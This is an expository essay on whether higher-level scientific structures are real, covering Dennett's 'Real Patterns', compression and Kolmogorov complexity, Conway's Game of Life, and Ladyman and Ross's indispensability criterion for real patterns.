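# Real patterns and the reality of higher-level structures in the sciences

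## What does it mean to ask whether a higher-level structure is real?

The pressure of a gas is the average force its molecules exert on each unit of area of the container's walls. A single molecule has a mass, a position and a velocity, but no pressure. Yet pressure follows laws. Halving the volume of a sealed gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, to a good approximation, whether the gas is helium or nitrogen. An engineer can rely on this without knowing where any molecule is.

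Philosophers call pressure a higher-level property because it belongs to a description that leaves out the individual molecules. Most sciences deal largely with things of this kind, such as species, markets, beliefs, storms, and the algorithm that a computer runs. Everyone agrees that it is useful to talk about them. The dispute is over why, and over whether a complete account of the world that mentioned only particles would miss something real.

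One simple answer is that only the lowest level is real, and "pressure" is shorthand for what molecules do. This has some appeal, because nothing happens in the gas that the molecules do not do. But it does not distinguish pressure from caloric, the weightless heat fluid that eighteenth-century chemists believed in and their successors gave up. Scientists had good reasons to keep pressure and drop caloric, and the answer does not account for those reasons. It also implies that molecules are not real, because they consist of nuclei and electrons, and nobody knows whether physics has found the lowest level yet.

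The opposite answer, that everything a useful theory includes is real, faces the problem that useful theories include many things nobody believes in. Economists get results by assuming perfectly rational agents with perfect information. Biologists speak of a single gene "for" a trait that many genes affect. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) gives both as examples of oversimplifications that scientists knowingly accept to make calculations easier.

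Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and two critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith took centres of gravity to be useful fictions, because the Earth and the Moon are not point masses, though it often does no harm to calculate as if they were. Fred Dretske took them to be real. Dennett replied by defining his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. It is an abstract point, as well defined as any centre of gravity, but no science has any use for it. Any doubt about whether abstract points exist applies equally to both, so the more interesting problem is to say what a centre of gravity has that the sock centre lacks.

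### From Hanson to the MIT Press volume

Several philosophers have tried to answer this question using the idea of a pattern. *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister 2026) points out that a pattern belongs wholly to neither the world nor the person who notices it. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958, reprinted 1965), Norwood Hanson described two microbiologists looking at the same slide. One sees an artefact, a clot left in the cell by bad staining. The other sees an organ, the Golgi body, and asks why staining should produce artefacts in this case when biologists find every other organ by staining too. Hanson argued from such cases that the theories scientists hold shape what they see. He thought that the organisation of a picture is not an extra line in it, just as a tune is not an extra note.

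In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data from phenomena. Repeated thermometer readings of melting lead vary, and their average, about 327 degrees Celsius, need not match any one of them. The readings are data, and the melting point is the phenomenon. A theory of molecular structure explains the melting point, but no theory explains why a particular reading came out as it did, since that depends on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and the observer's eye. Different kinds of data can also reveal the same phenomenon. In 1973 physicists at CERN found evidence of weak neutral currents, an effect of one of the four fundamental forces, in roughly 100 of 290,000 bubble-chamber photographs, and a second group at the American laboratory NAL found it in 8 of about 330 records from electronic detectors. Bogen and Woodward wrote that if only one very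 special body of data reveals an alleged phenomenon, it is suspected of being an artefact. The Golgi body passed this test because electron microscopes show it too. McAllister interprets Bogen and Woodward as treating patterns in data as evidence for phenomena. How closely phenomena and patterns are related remains disputed, and Jochen Apel (2011) rejects the stronger reading that phenomena simply are patterns in data sets.

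Dennett arrived at patterns independently in 1991, with a test taken from information theory, and James Ladyman and Don Ross built a stricter version of it into a general metaphysics of science in 2007. In 2022 Dennett, Ross, Steve Petersen and Tyler Millhouse organised the Santa Fe Institute's online workshop *Real Patterns in Science and Cognition*, where McAllister gave a talk on whether any pattern fails to be real. A volume from MIT Press followed in 2026. Dennett had meant to reply to each chapter but died before the book was finished, Millhouse recalled in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

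### Bits, rules and exceptions

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Sending a black-and-white picture of 900 dots by listing every dot takes 900 bits, and Dennett calls such a list the bit map. The term can also be used for any other record that lists its elements one by one without shortening, such as a record of coin tosses or of the positions of molecules. A bit map uses more bits than necessary for an orderly picture, but it works for every picture, including a random scatter of dots.

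If the data have some order, a sender can do better by stating a rule and then listing the places where the rule goes wrong. The description length is the number of bits that both parts take together:

$$\text{description length} = L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where $L(M)$ is the length of the rule, or model, and $L(D \mid M)$ is the length of whatever one must add to recover the data exactly. Data are compressible if some description of this kind comes out shorter than the bit map.

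Paweł Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses the 16-bit string 0110111001101110 as an example. He leaves out the bits needed to encode "repeat $n$ times" and counts one bit for each exception. One bit is too few, because identifying which of the 16 positions is an exception takes four bits. The last column of the table therefore recalculates the total using four bits per exception.

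| Rule | Bits for the rule | Exceptions | Total at 1 bit each | Total at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 eight times | 2 | 10 | 12 | 42 |
| Repeat 01101111 twice | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| Repeat 01101110 twice | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| List every bit | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

Gładziejewski compares the first, second and fourth rules and prefers the second, in line with the minimum description length principle, under which a modeller should choose the rule with the smallest total. The third rule, which he does not list, has a smaller total because the string is 01101110 written twice. Comparing rules identifies only the best of those compared. The result also depends a good deal on how many bits each exception takes. At one bit per exception, the crude rule "repeat 01" seems to capture a pattern, but at four bits it is far worse than having no rule.

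The rest of this literature calls the exceptions noise, meaning the part of the data that a given pattern leaves unexplained. What counts as noise therefore depends on the pattern. In the same string, ten of the sixteen bits are noise relative to the first rule, and none are relative to the third. McAllister likewise treats noise as whatever remains when the pattern is subtracted from the data set. This remainder may or may not have causes, though the scatter in the lead readings, for example, certainly has them.

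A pattern can be a statistical regularity rather than an exact rule. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* compares how far sequences can be compressed as their length $n$ grows. A sequence that repeats a fixed block needs little more than a statement of its length, so its description grows only as $\log n$. A sequence of fair coin tosses almost certainly cannot be compressed at all. Sequences with only a statistical regularity fall in between and can be compressed to a fixed fraction of $n$. For a coin that lands heads four times in five, that fraction is about 72 per cent, even though nobody can predict any single toss with certainty.

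### The shortest program

The table above depends on which rules someone thought to try and on how they priced them. Kolmogorov complexity removes the first kind of dependence by allowing every rule that a computer can follow. For a string $x$ and a universal computer $U$ (one that can run any program),

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

that is, the length $\ell(p)$ of the shortest program $p$ that prints $x$ and then halts. The string 01 repeated a million times has a very short program. A string without any pattern has none much shorter than itself, because the program has to contain the string.

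Most strings cannot be compressed by much. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but only $2^n - 1$ programs with fewer than $n$ bits, so at least one string of every length has no shorter program. This argument appears in *Quantum Kolmogorov Complexity*. By the same count, fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. A long record that shrinks to half its size is therefore very unlikely to have done so by chance.

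The choice of computer still matters, though only up to a point. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal computers $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$, the same for all strings, with

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The theorem holds because anyone who has a short program for $V$ can run it on $U$ by putting a translator in front of it, and the translator's length does not depend on $x$. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with the programming languages LISP and Python. The constant may be large, but it matters little once the strings are long enough. For short strings, it can outweigh everything else. As *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out, the theorem sets no upper limit on $c$, and one could design a language with a one-letter command for the sixteen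 bits in the table. So the theorem gives a realist about patterns objective facts about large differences in length over long records. But where the lengths of two rival descriptions differ by less than the length of the translator, the choice of language can decide which is shorter.

A second, more awkward limit is that no program can take an arbitrary string $x$ and return its Kolmogorov complexity. We cannot find it by running every program shorter than $x$ and seeing which ones print $x$, because some programs run forever and no general method can tell which ones will (the halting problem). We can run them all side by side and record the length of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. This length can only fall, but there is in general no way to know when it has stopped falling. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) describes $K$ as uncomputable but approximable from above.

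Finding a short description of the data proves that they are compressible, but failing to find one proves very little. Dennett mentions the "random" numbers that an ordinary computer supplies, which look patternless even though a few lines of code generate the whole series. In practice, researchers settle for a fixed family of models and a fixed way of measuring description length, as in the table, so their results depend partly on the family they chose.

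### Coarse-graining and interpretation maps

Every description so far has been exact, meaning that the receiver can rebuild the bit map from it. A pressure gauge's reading is not exact in this sense, because an enormous number of different molecular arrangements give the same reading. This is an example of coarse-graining, which means grouping many detailed states into fewer, less detailed ones. Similarly, ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible sequences but only eleven possible totals of heads, and 252 of those sequences have a total of five.

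Characterising a gas by its pressure compresses a vast amount of information about its molecules, as Gładziejewski writes, but only in a loose sense. Nobody can recover the velocities from the pressure, and a list of corrections that restored them would be nearly as long as the original bit map. The gas law does allow exact compression of different data, such as a two-column table of the volumes and pressures of a sealed gas at one temperature. It lets a sender replace the pressure column with a single constant and some small corrections. So a claim that something is a pattern is incomplete until we know which data it is a pattern in, and for higher-level structures those data have often already been coarse-grained.

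Coarse-grainings are also easy to invent. One could sort the states of a gas by whether the number of molecules in the left half of the box is odd or even. This property is well defined but, like the lost sock centre, useless, since it flips every time one molecule crosses the middle and no law connects it with anything an engineer can measure.

An interpretation map goes further than grouping by assigning a state of some higher-level model to each state of a lower-level system. For an abacus, the map takes each arrangement of beads to a number. If beads that the map takes to 7 are moved by the standard procedure for adding 5, they end in an arrangement that the map takes to 12. Because the changes in the beads match the changes in the arithmetic, the abacus instantiates addition under that map. The qualification "under that map" is necessary because the same beads under a different map instantiate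 something else, or nothing of interest. The definition also allows a map so long and contrived that the map itself does all the arithmetic. Millhouse responds to this problem with a criterion that judges a pattern by how simple a map it needs.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the unit's activation. The weights encode what the network has learned. Nobody writes them by hand; training adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs are good enough. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Large networks have many billions of weights.

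In one respect a network is easier to study than a gas, because anyone who has the file can print every weight and, for any input, every activation. This complete bit map is close to unreadable, so researchers describe networks at a higher level. They report that some combination of activations represents a property of the input, or that some group of units carries out a recognisable algorithm. No single weight represents a language or adds two numbers, just as no molecule has a pressure. Each report relies on a coarse-graining of the activations and an interpretation map, both of which a person or another program has chosen. With enough freedom in choosing them, someone could report structure in a network whose weights were random.

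## When does Dennett count a pattern as real?

Dennett wrote *Real Patterns* to defend a position between two views of beliefs that philosophers usually treat as the only options. One is that beliefs exist and neuroscience will confirm this, as biology did for viruses. The other is that beliefs, like banshees, do not exist.

Dennett began from the fact that talking about people's beliefs helps us predict what they will do. If you throw a brick at a man, he will duck. Anyone can predict this from what the man sees and wants, but nobody could predict it by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the nerve signals from his eyes to his muscles. Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Prediction cannot succeed where there is no order, so people who take the intentional stance must be relying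 on some pattern in the world. Dennett wanted to know where that pattern is and whether it is real.

Dennett set aside the question of whether abstract objects exist at all. Following the philosopher Arthur Fine, he took the objects of science at face value and asked only whether beliefs are as real as electrons or centres of gravity. A centre of gravity differs from the lost sock centre because it is useful for prediction. An engineer who knows a bus's centre of gravity can work out how far the bus can lean before tipping over. Dennett called centres of gravity "good" abstract objects, and he used some very simple pictures to say more exactly what makes something good in this sense.

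### Bar code

Dennett's six pictures, which he calls frames A to F, each have 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed each row as ten black dots, then ten white dots, and so on, which makes five black bars. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. The program also changed some of the dots at random, more in some frames than in others. In frame D the bars are almost perfect. Frame F looks like pure noise, and readers have to trust Dennett that the same program made it.

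Dennett thought that a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise, so saying that frame F contains bar code because of how the frame was made stretches the word "pattern" too far. To explain what "could" means here, he borrowed a definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who counts a series as random if no description much shorter than the series itself will reproduce it. Dennett reversed this definition to say that a pattern in some data is real if the data have a description "more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can concoct it".

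The second half of the criterion makes patterns independent of any particular observer. Suppose someone writes 1 for black and 0 for white, then converts the dots to hexadecimal, which replaces every four binary digits with one symbol. A clean row of bar code now begins FFC00FFC00. The next row looks different because a row of ninety dots does not divide evenly into fours, so the next one starts halfway through a symbol. A single wrong dot can turn an F into a 7, B, D or E. With a fair amount of noise, few people would notice any order in the result, though it contains exactly the same information as the picture. Aames (2021), in *Real Pattern Emergence*, makes the same point with a photograph of a face converted to binary digits, and concludes that the criterion requires only a potential observer. Knowledge also affects which patterns people notice. Expert chess players can accurately recall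 a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random, while beginners find both equally hard.

Dennett counts a description only if it belongs to a general system that could transmit any frame. This rules out naming the six frames A to F and transmitting only the letter F, which would take a few bits. There are $2^{900}$ possible frames, so a system with a name for each of them needs names up to 900 bits long. Limiting the system to six names would not help either, because the receiver would need a codebook containing a bit map for each of the six frames.

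An honest description of frame D gives the rule and then the exceptions, such as dots 57 and 88. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits. If one per cent of the dots are wrong, listing them takes about 90 bits, a large saving. But at ten per cent the list takes 900 bits, as many as the bit map, although anyone can still see the bars. So Dennett's description needs a better code than a plain list of positions. When a fraction $p$ of the dots is wrong and the errors fall at random, the best possible code for the exceptions needs on average

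$$900 \times H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The same formula gives the figure of 72 per cent for the coin that lands heads four times in five. Dennett did not work out totals for his frames. The figures below are a separate calculation from the formula, for five levels of noise. He gives 25 per cent as the level in frames A and C.

| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list each position | Bits with the best code | Saving before the cost of the rule |
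|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 0 |

The bits needed to state the rule must also be subtracted from the last column. Suppose the rule "ten rows of ninety, ten black, ten white, and so on" takes 100 bits in the chosen language. At 33 per cent noise the whole description is then 23 bits longer than the bit map, so by Dennett's criterion the frame contains no bar code. If the same program prints a frame twice as large, the saving before subtracting the rule rises to about 153 bits while the rule stays almost the same length, so the bar code counts as real. At 50 per cent noise the saving per dot is zero, so the bar code would not count as real in a frame of any size.

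It seems odd that a pattern should become real because someone collected more data. Dennett describes a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger body of data, and applying the criterion to that larger body would remove the oddity. But someone who had only the 900 dots could not then tell whether they contain a real pattern. At 33 per cent noise, the saving of 77 bits is small compared with the length of a typical translator, so switching languages could also change whether the pattern counts as real, though at one per cent noise it almost certainly could not.

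Images similarly become gradually less compressible as noise is added. The website Geometry Matters reproduces a test by Tyler Millhouse with six pictures, starting with a checkerboard and getting noisier. Each takes up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. In order of increasing noise, they compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

Often it is enough to know that frames A and C are each bar code with 25 per cent noise, even though their dots differ in many places. This description is a drastic coarse-graining, since roughly $2^{725}$ different frames have exactly 225 wrong dots. For other purposes people want the noise removed, as a copy-editor removes misspellings. Dennett allows that our interests determine which of these descriptions we use and when we count two frames as the same, but whether frame A is compressible does not depend on our interests. Frame A is compressible as long as the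 rule takes fewer than about 170 bits.

### The Game of Life

Beliefs are much further from the physical facts than black bars are from dots. As a step between them, Dennett used the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time passes in ticks. What a cell does next depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on:

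- If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick.
- In every other case the cell is off at the next tick.

These are all the laws of physics that the grid has. Anyone who knows the state of every cell at one tick can work out every later state with complete certainty. Four cells in a square never change, because each has exactly three neighbours that are on. Three cells in a line alternate between lying flat and standing upright. The most famous configuration is the glider, which has five cells:

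```
Time 0     Time 1     Time 2     Time 3     Time 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

After four ticks the glider's original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right. People who play with Life say that the glider has moved, although the cells are fixed places on the grid. They talk in the same way of other objects, such as an "eater", a configuration that destroys a glider in four ticks and then returns to its own shape. Dennett calls this level of description the design level, and points out that it includes persisting objects and motion, which a description of the cells does not.

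It also makes prediction much easier. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, working out 400 ticks cell by cell means applying the rule 400 million times. Someone who knows about gliders can say immediately that this one will be 100 cells lower and 100 cells to the right, provided nothing gets in its way. That condition isn't needed at the physical level. Design-level predictions are quick but sometimes wrong, because other debris on the grid can break a glider.

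With enough gliders and eaters, one can build a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation and so could play chess against itself. William Poundstone, whose book on Life Dennett relies on, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal Turing machine would take about $10^{13}$ cells. At one millimetre per cell, a screen displaying it would have to be three kilometres across.

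Dennett imagines a chess-playing Turing machine built in the Game of Life. An observer who didn't know what it was would see only a haze of flickering dots. One who guessed correctly could map configurations to symbols, then predict the dots by following the machine's program. A better map would take configurations to chess moves. The observer could then take the intentional stance, work out White's best move, and predict that the stream of gliders representing it will appear next. Dennett compares this with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which would take about a billion billion applications of the rule. The shortcut is riskier, because the program may play badly or debris may break the machine.

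This saves computation, but Dennett's criterion measures savings in bits, and a description can save one without the other. To send the complete history of a Life grid, one needs only the first state and the rule, since the receiver can calculate the rest. Adding gliders or chess to that description does not shorten it. A list of gliders and their positions can still count as a description of a real pattern, because the criterion compares it only with the bit map of the whole history, not with the shortest description available. The chess description is worth having because it lets an observer with limited time predict what would otherwise take far too long to calculate, not because it saves bits, and the same is true of descriptions in terms of beliefs. Dennett moves from bits to predictions without saying much about the difference, and Ladyman and Ross later required a real pattern to be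 indispensable as well.

### When two patterns conflict

Dennett illustrates the role of prediction with two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in the same series. Jones bets on simple bar code and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his much more complicated rule fails only five per cent of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real than Jones's. Jones replies that his own pattern cannot be an illusion, because he is getting rich by betting on it.

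Suppose that Jones is wrong 33 per cent of the time and that both men bet at even odds. Jones makes an average profit of 34 cents on every dollar he stakes, and Brown makes 90. Jones earns more if he can place three bets in the time Brown needs to work out one. Whether he should switch to Brown's rule depends on how serious mistakes are and how fast he has to decide. Dennett thought that evolution and culture had already made many such choices for us. He borrowed an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt: an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, while an anteater treats an area full of ants as a single source of food.

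Dennett counts a pattern as real if it has any description shorter than the bit map, so both gamblers, Brown and Jones, can have found real patterns, even though Brown has the better record. Comparing the lengths of their descriptions would show only whose is shorter, so it can't settle their argument. On a frame of 900 dots, Brown's exceptions take about 258 bits and Jones's about 823, so Brown's description is at least as short as Jones's if Brown's rule is at most 565 bits longer.

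Dennett then has Jones and Brown interpret a person, Ella. Each attributes a set of beliefs and desires to her, and the two sets mostly agree. Usually both men predict correctly. Sometimes both are wrong, and they treat the errors as noise. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is. Dennett supposes that these wins and losses have no order that either man could use to improve his interpretation. In one case Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not.

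If she does, Dennett thinks Brown was not necessarily right all along about what she believed and wanted. Jones can treat his failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster. In her last moments the evidence would come to favour Brown, and a detailed enough study of her brain might have favoured him earlier. But such a study would no longer be an interpretation of Ella in terms of beliefs and desires. Both men had given up that detail in exchange for a practical way of predicting her. Dennett claims only that two good interpretations could conflict, even over something this important, with no deeper fact to decide between them. We can still reject an interpretation if the interpreter has to invent ever stranger beliefs to explain away mistakes.

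Dennett disagrees with Donald Davidson on this point. Both accepted W. V. Quine's thesis that two ways of translating a language could fit all the evidence equally well, with nothing to make one of them correct. Davidson thought this no more worrying than the fact that we can measure temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Dennett thought the comparison failed because Jones and Brown will bet against each other, while someone who says 32 degrees Fahrenheit and someone who says 0 degrees Celsius never will.

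Simple arithmetic makes the conflict look less deep than Dennett suggests. Suppose both men answer 100 yes-or-no questions about what Ella will do, each gets 80 right, and they disagree on 20. One of them must be right each time they disagree, and since their records are equal, each is right in ten of those cases. So they are both right in 70 of the 80 cases where they agree, or 87.5 per cent. A third gambler who knows both interpretations can win a larger share of bets than either man by betting only when they agree. The best description of Ella may then be one that leaves her beliefs open wherever the two men disagree. This supports Dennett's claim that nothing makes either man right about the disputed cases, but it makes it less clear that Ella has two conflicting sets of beliefs rather than one set with gaps.

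Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to explain why we think of minds as real, and that Dennett avoids saying exactly how beliefs relate to anything physical. He finds Davidson's version more realistic, but still not realistic enough. The first objection seems fair. In a frame of perfect bar code, a rule that covers only the first two bars can save a few bits, so the criterion counts it as describing a real pattern too. The second objection is harder to assess, because Dennett does have a view of how beliefs relate to the brain, though a loose one.

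### Does the pattern need a matching one in the brain?

Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are physical structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought" much as a computer stores sentences. On his view, the pattern we find in people's behaviour is evidence of real beliefs only if a clearer version of it exists in the brain. Slips of the tongue, lapses of attention and observers' mistakes then blur what we see in behaviour. Dennett calls this view "industrial-strength Realism". It explains the pattern as one would explain the bar-code frames, which a program made by printing perfect bars and then adding noise.

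Dennett made a second set of pictures to show that another explanation is possible. He began with black dots scattered around five evenly spaced positions, densest at each position and thinning out gradually to either side, so that there were no edges. He then ran a program that repeatedly picked a random strip three dots high and one dot wide and gave all three dots the colour most of them already had. Stray dots gradually disappeared, and bars with fairly sharp edges emerged. The result looks much like a bar code with some noise, but the program never contained a clean set of bars.

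Beliefs could get their sharp outlines in a similar way. Words are discrete, and a person who states an opinion has to choose some of them, even if what is going on in her brain is a matter of degree. Paul Churchland compares a spoken sentence to a one-dimensional projection of a four- or five-dimensional solid. Dennett adds that selection can make a system conform to a rule that is not written anywhere in it, as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics.

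The pictures show that a clean pattern need not come from a clean process. They are not evidence that beliefs arise as the second set of bars did, and we would have to look at brains to find that out. Likewise, a clean pattern in what a language model does need not come from a clean process inside it. Dennett also says that even someone with good evidence about which process made a picture may reasonably ignore it and keep using bar code. That is often right for betting on dots, but smoothing tends to displace the edges of the bars by a dot or so, while the original program almost always puts them in exactly the right place. Someone who knows that smoothing made the picture can therefore expect errors near the edges, which puts them in Brown's position rather than Jones's.

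Churchland accepted that people predict each other well by talking about beliefs, but expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that we would stop talking about beliefs altogether. Dennett called this expectation a hunch. He agreed that a more detailed description of the brain will predict some of what now looks like noise, but thought it might take too much effort to use. The most detailed description, a bit map of the brain, would predict best but be useless in a conversation.

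Dennett put Richard Rorty at the other end, describing him as holding that the pattern exists only in the eye of the beholder. On this view, perhaps people seem to predict each other well only because they encourage each other to think so. Dennett answered that this would leave no difference between talk of beliefs and astrology, which also has many satisfied users. He wrote that people have become rich by selling astrological patterns, but never by betting on them. A sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas because the chart shows where the rocks are, and Dennett thought the success of belief talk calls for the same kind of explanation. Two years later, in *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) conceded that he had been unfair to label Rorty's view "irrealism".

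Dennett holds that beliefs have effects, even though they need not be separate parts of the brain. Some readers of a draft thought he was denying this, and he replied in a footnote that whoever finds a predictive pattern of this kind has already found a causal power. His example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window, which would draw more people in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York would come to believe that lunch is free. The size of the crowd would depend heavily on what the sign means and very little on its typeface, so an explanation of the crowd should cite the belief.

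The example is convincing, but prediction alone does not make it so. In a bar-code frame, five black dots in a row are good evidence that the next dot is black. Yet painting those five white would not change the next one, because the program printed all six and none affects the others. We can tell that the sign's meaning matters because someone can change the meaning, keep the typeface fixed, and watch the crowd shrink. Dennett mentions such manipulation when he defines a causal power. His claim holds for patterns that pass this kind of test, but many predictive patterns would fail it.

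### Haugeland's objection

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in "Pattern and Being" (1993) that Dennett had failed to distinguish between different ideas of what a pattern is. In his reply, published the same year, Dennett reports two complaints and admits one of them, that he switched between asking whether patterns are real and asking whether their elements are. He had never doubted that the dots were real, and had meant to ask about things such as bars, which exist only as features of a pattern.

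Haugeland's other complaint was that Dennett used two definitions of a pattern. The first is something an observer can recognise. The second is an order in the data that exists whether or not any particular observer can recognise it. Dennett replied that the definition of randomness unites them. A random series has no pattern, and anything someone seems to see in it is an illusion. Any other series has a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if that observer would have to be the whole universe.

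This reply works, but it means that requiring a pattern to be recognisable adds very little. For any compressible series, a possible device with the short description built in would trivially recognise it. No single device could recognise every such series, because no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. So "recognisable in principle" means much the same as "compressible", and Dennett could have left observers out of his definition.

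Haugeland had a richer view, which one participant explains in *Reading for Feburary*, an online reading group on his essay started by Streetlight (2016). On this interpretation, to recognise an object is to hold it to standards that it could fail to meet, and these standards belong to a larger pattern. We can say that someone believes it is raining only because the belief fits with much else that she says, does and wants, and the demand that it fit is part of what makes it a belief. Neither the objects nor the larger pattern comes first.

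If that is right, Dennett is wrong to describe every pattern as an arrangement of elements that are already there. He replied that the words "boat" and "coat" differ only in their first letter, but a reader may recognise a blurred word as "boat" from its context and only then make out the "b". Someone might even recognise the word without knowing any letters. A pattern can therefore be made up of existing elements even if someone recognises the pattern before the elements. He also said that by recognition he had meant only telling things apart and reacting to them differently, and that a more technical word would have avoided the misunderstanding.

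The example answers Haugeland for letters and dots. A dot is black whether or not it is part of a bar. Ella is a harder case. In Dennett's picture of her two interpretations, the dots stand for beliefs and desires, not bodily movements, and Jones and Brown disagree about some of the dots. So they have no agreed bit map of her beliefs to try to compress. Dennett can still appeal to a record of her movements and brain states, which does not depend on how anyone interprets her, and treat her beliefs as features of the pattern in that record. His admission about elements and features points in this direction. But no one has such a record, and no one could reconstruct every movement of a person's body from a set of beliefs. For people, then, his criterion remains an analogy with the dots, supported by successful prediction rather than a count of bits.

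At the end of *Real Patterns*, Dennett asks whether his view is a kind of realism or instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for prediction and that the things they describe need not exist. He thought his view was clearer than either word, and left the choice to anyone who still found them helpful. In 1991 he had called it "mild realism", but in the 1993 reply he described that as at least a tactical mistake. He had once let the philosopher Ned Block call him an instrumentalist and regretted it, because people assumed that any argument against instrumentalism must also refute him. Haugeland insisted that Dennett was doing ontology, the study of what exists, whether he liked it or not. Dennett answered that philosophers should first agree on the ontology of simpler things such as smiles, voices and centres of gravity. Until they did, he was content to add his own view to the list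 of puzzles.

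## Must a real pattern be indispensable?

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross adopted Dennett's idea and tried to tighten it. McAllister explains that they wanted to avoid two results Dennett seemed willing to accept. One is that there are far too many real patterns, since a rule for only the first two bars of a clean bar-code frame, or only its top half, also saves bits. The other is that what is real seems to depend on the observer. Jones accepts being wrong a third of the time, so he finds bar code in the dots, while someone who can't tolerate that much noise finds only Brown's more complicated pattern.

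Ladyman and Ross's remedy was to admit only those patterns that are needed for a complete and exact reconstruction of the data. Suñé and Martínez (2019), in *Real patterns and indispensability*, call this the non-redundancy principle. It is meant to exclude duplicate patterns and, because the reconstruction must be exact, to keep a pattern's reality from depending on how much error someone will tolerate.

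### The 2007 definition

Ladyman and Ross's definition is hard to read, partly because they use "pattern" for any string at all, compressible or not. In plainer words, a pattern P is real if it meets these conditions:

- P is projectable.
- P has a model that carries information about some data D, in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map of D.
- No physically possible device could calculate D from information about another real pattern that has less logical depth than P.

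Ladyman and Ross say that x projects y if one can calculate y from x. Given the law of gravity, the positions and velocities of the planets today project the position of Mars next year. The law is projectable because it supports such calculations for many inputs that nobody has observed yet. If one input were enough, a machine with the single instruction "given x, print y" would pass the test. Suñé and Martínez doubt that requiring many inputs solves this problem, because someone could join all the inputs into one long x and all the outputs into one long y. They instead require that a very short all-purpose program can get y from x, so that x itself has to supply the information.

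The second condition mentions a model because scientists often have no direct access to a pattern. Nobody can take readings inside the Sun, but models of its interior carry information about what we observe.

### Logical depth

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced, is the time that program takes to run. The usual definition of depth also allows programs a few bits longer than the shortest, since a slightly longer program may run far faster.

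Suñé and Martínez give no example of a deep string, but we can define one using chess. The string has one digit for each of a million chess positions, which is 1 if White can force a win and 0 otherwise. The positions are chosen by some simple rule, and all have most of the pieces still on the board. A short program can print this string, because it needs only the rules of chess, the rule for choosing positions and an instruction to try every possible continuation. But no existing computer could finish running it.

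| String of a million bits | Shortest program | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated | Very short | Short |
| Coin tosses | About a million bits | Short |
| Chess results | Short | Very long, unless someone finds a shortcut |

The first two strings are at opposite extremes of Kolmogorov complexity, yet both are shallow, and only the chess results are deep. Depth seems promising for a theory of real patterns, because descriptions in terms of gliders or beliefs save calculation rather than bits. But the definition compares only the depths of two encodings and ignores the time needed to compute one from the other. The chess program is a short string that anyone could print immediately, so it is shallow and improves on the bit map, even though nobody could use it to find out who wins.

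John Collier, who worked with Ladyman and Ross on the book's main chapter on patterns, had argued elsewhere for depth as a measure of physical complexity. Suñé and Martínez consider depth an unusual choice and use Kolmogorov complexity instead. Their example strings are all shallow, so the substitution does not affect their argument.

### Physically possible observers

The words "physically possible" limit who or what can do the predicting. A pattern can be real even if no human could detect it, but physics must allow an observer who could. Dennett's reply to Haugeland had allowed patterns whose only possible observer was the whole universe. Ladyman (2024) explains in *Patterns All The Way Up* that he and Ross mentioned perspectives because the agents who use a theory are part of the world and cannot fit a complete description of themselves into their own model. These agents also need some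 channel through which information about the system reaches them, and internal states with which to calculate.

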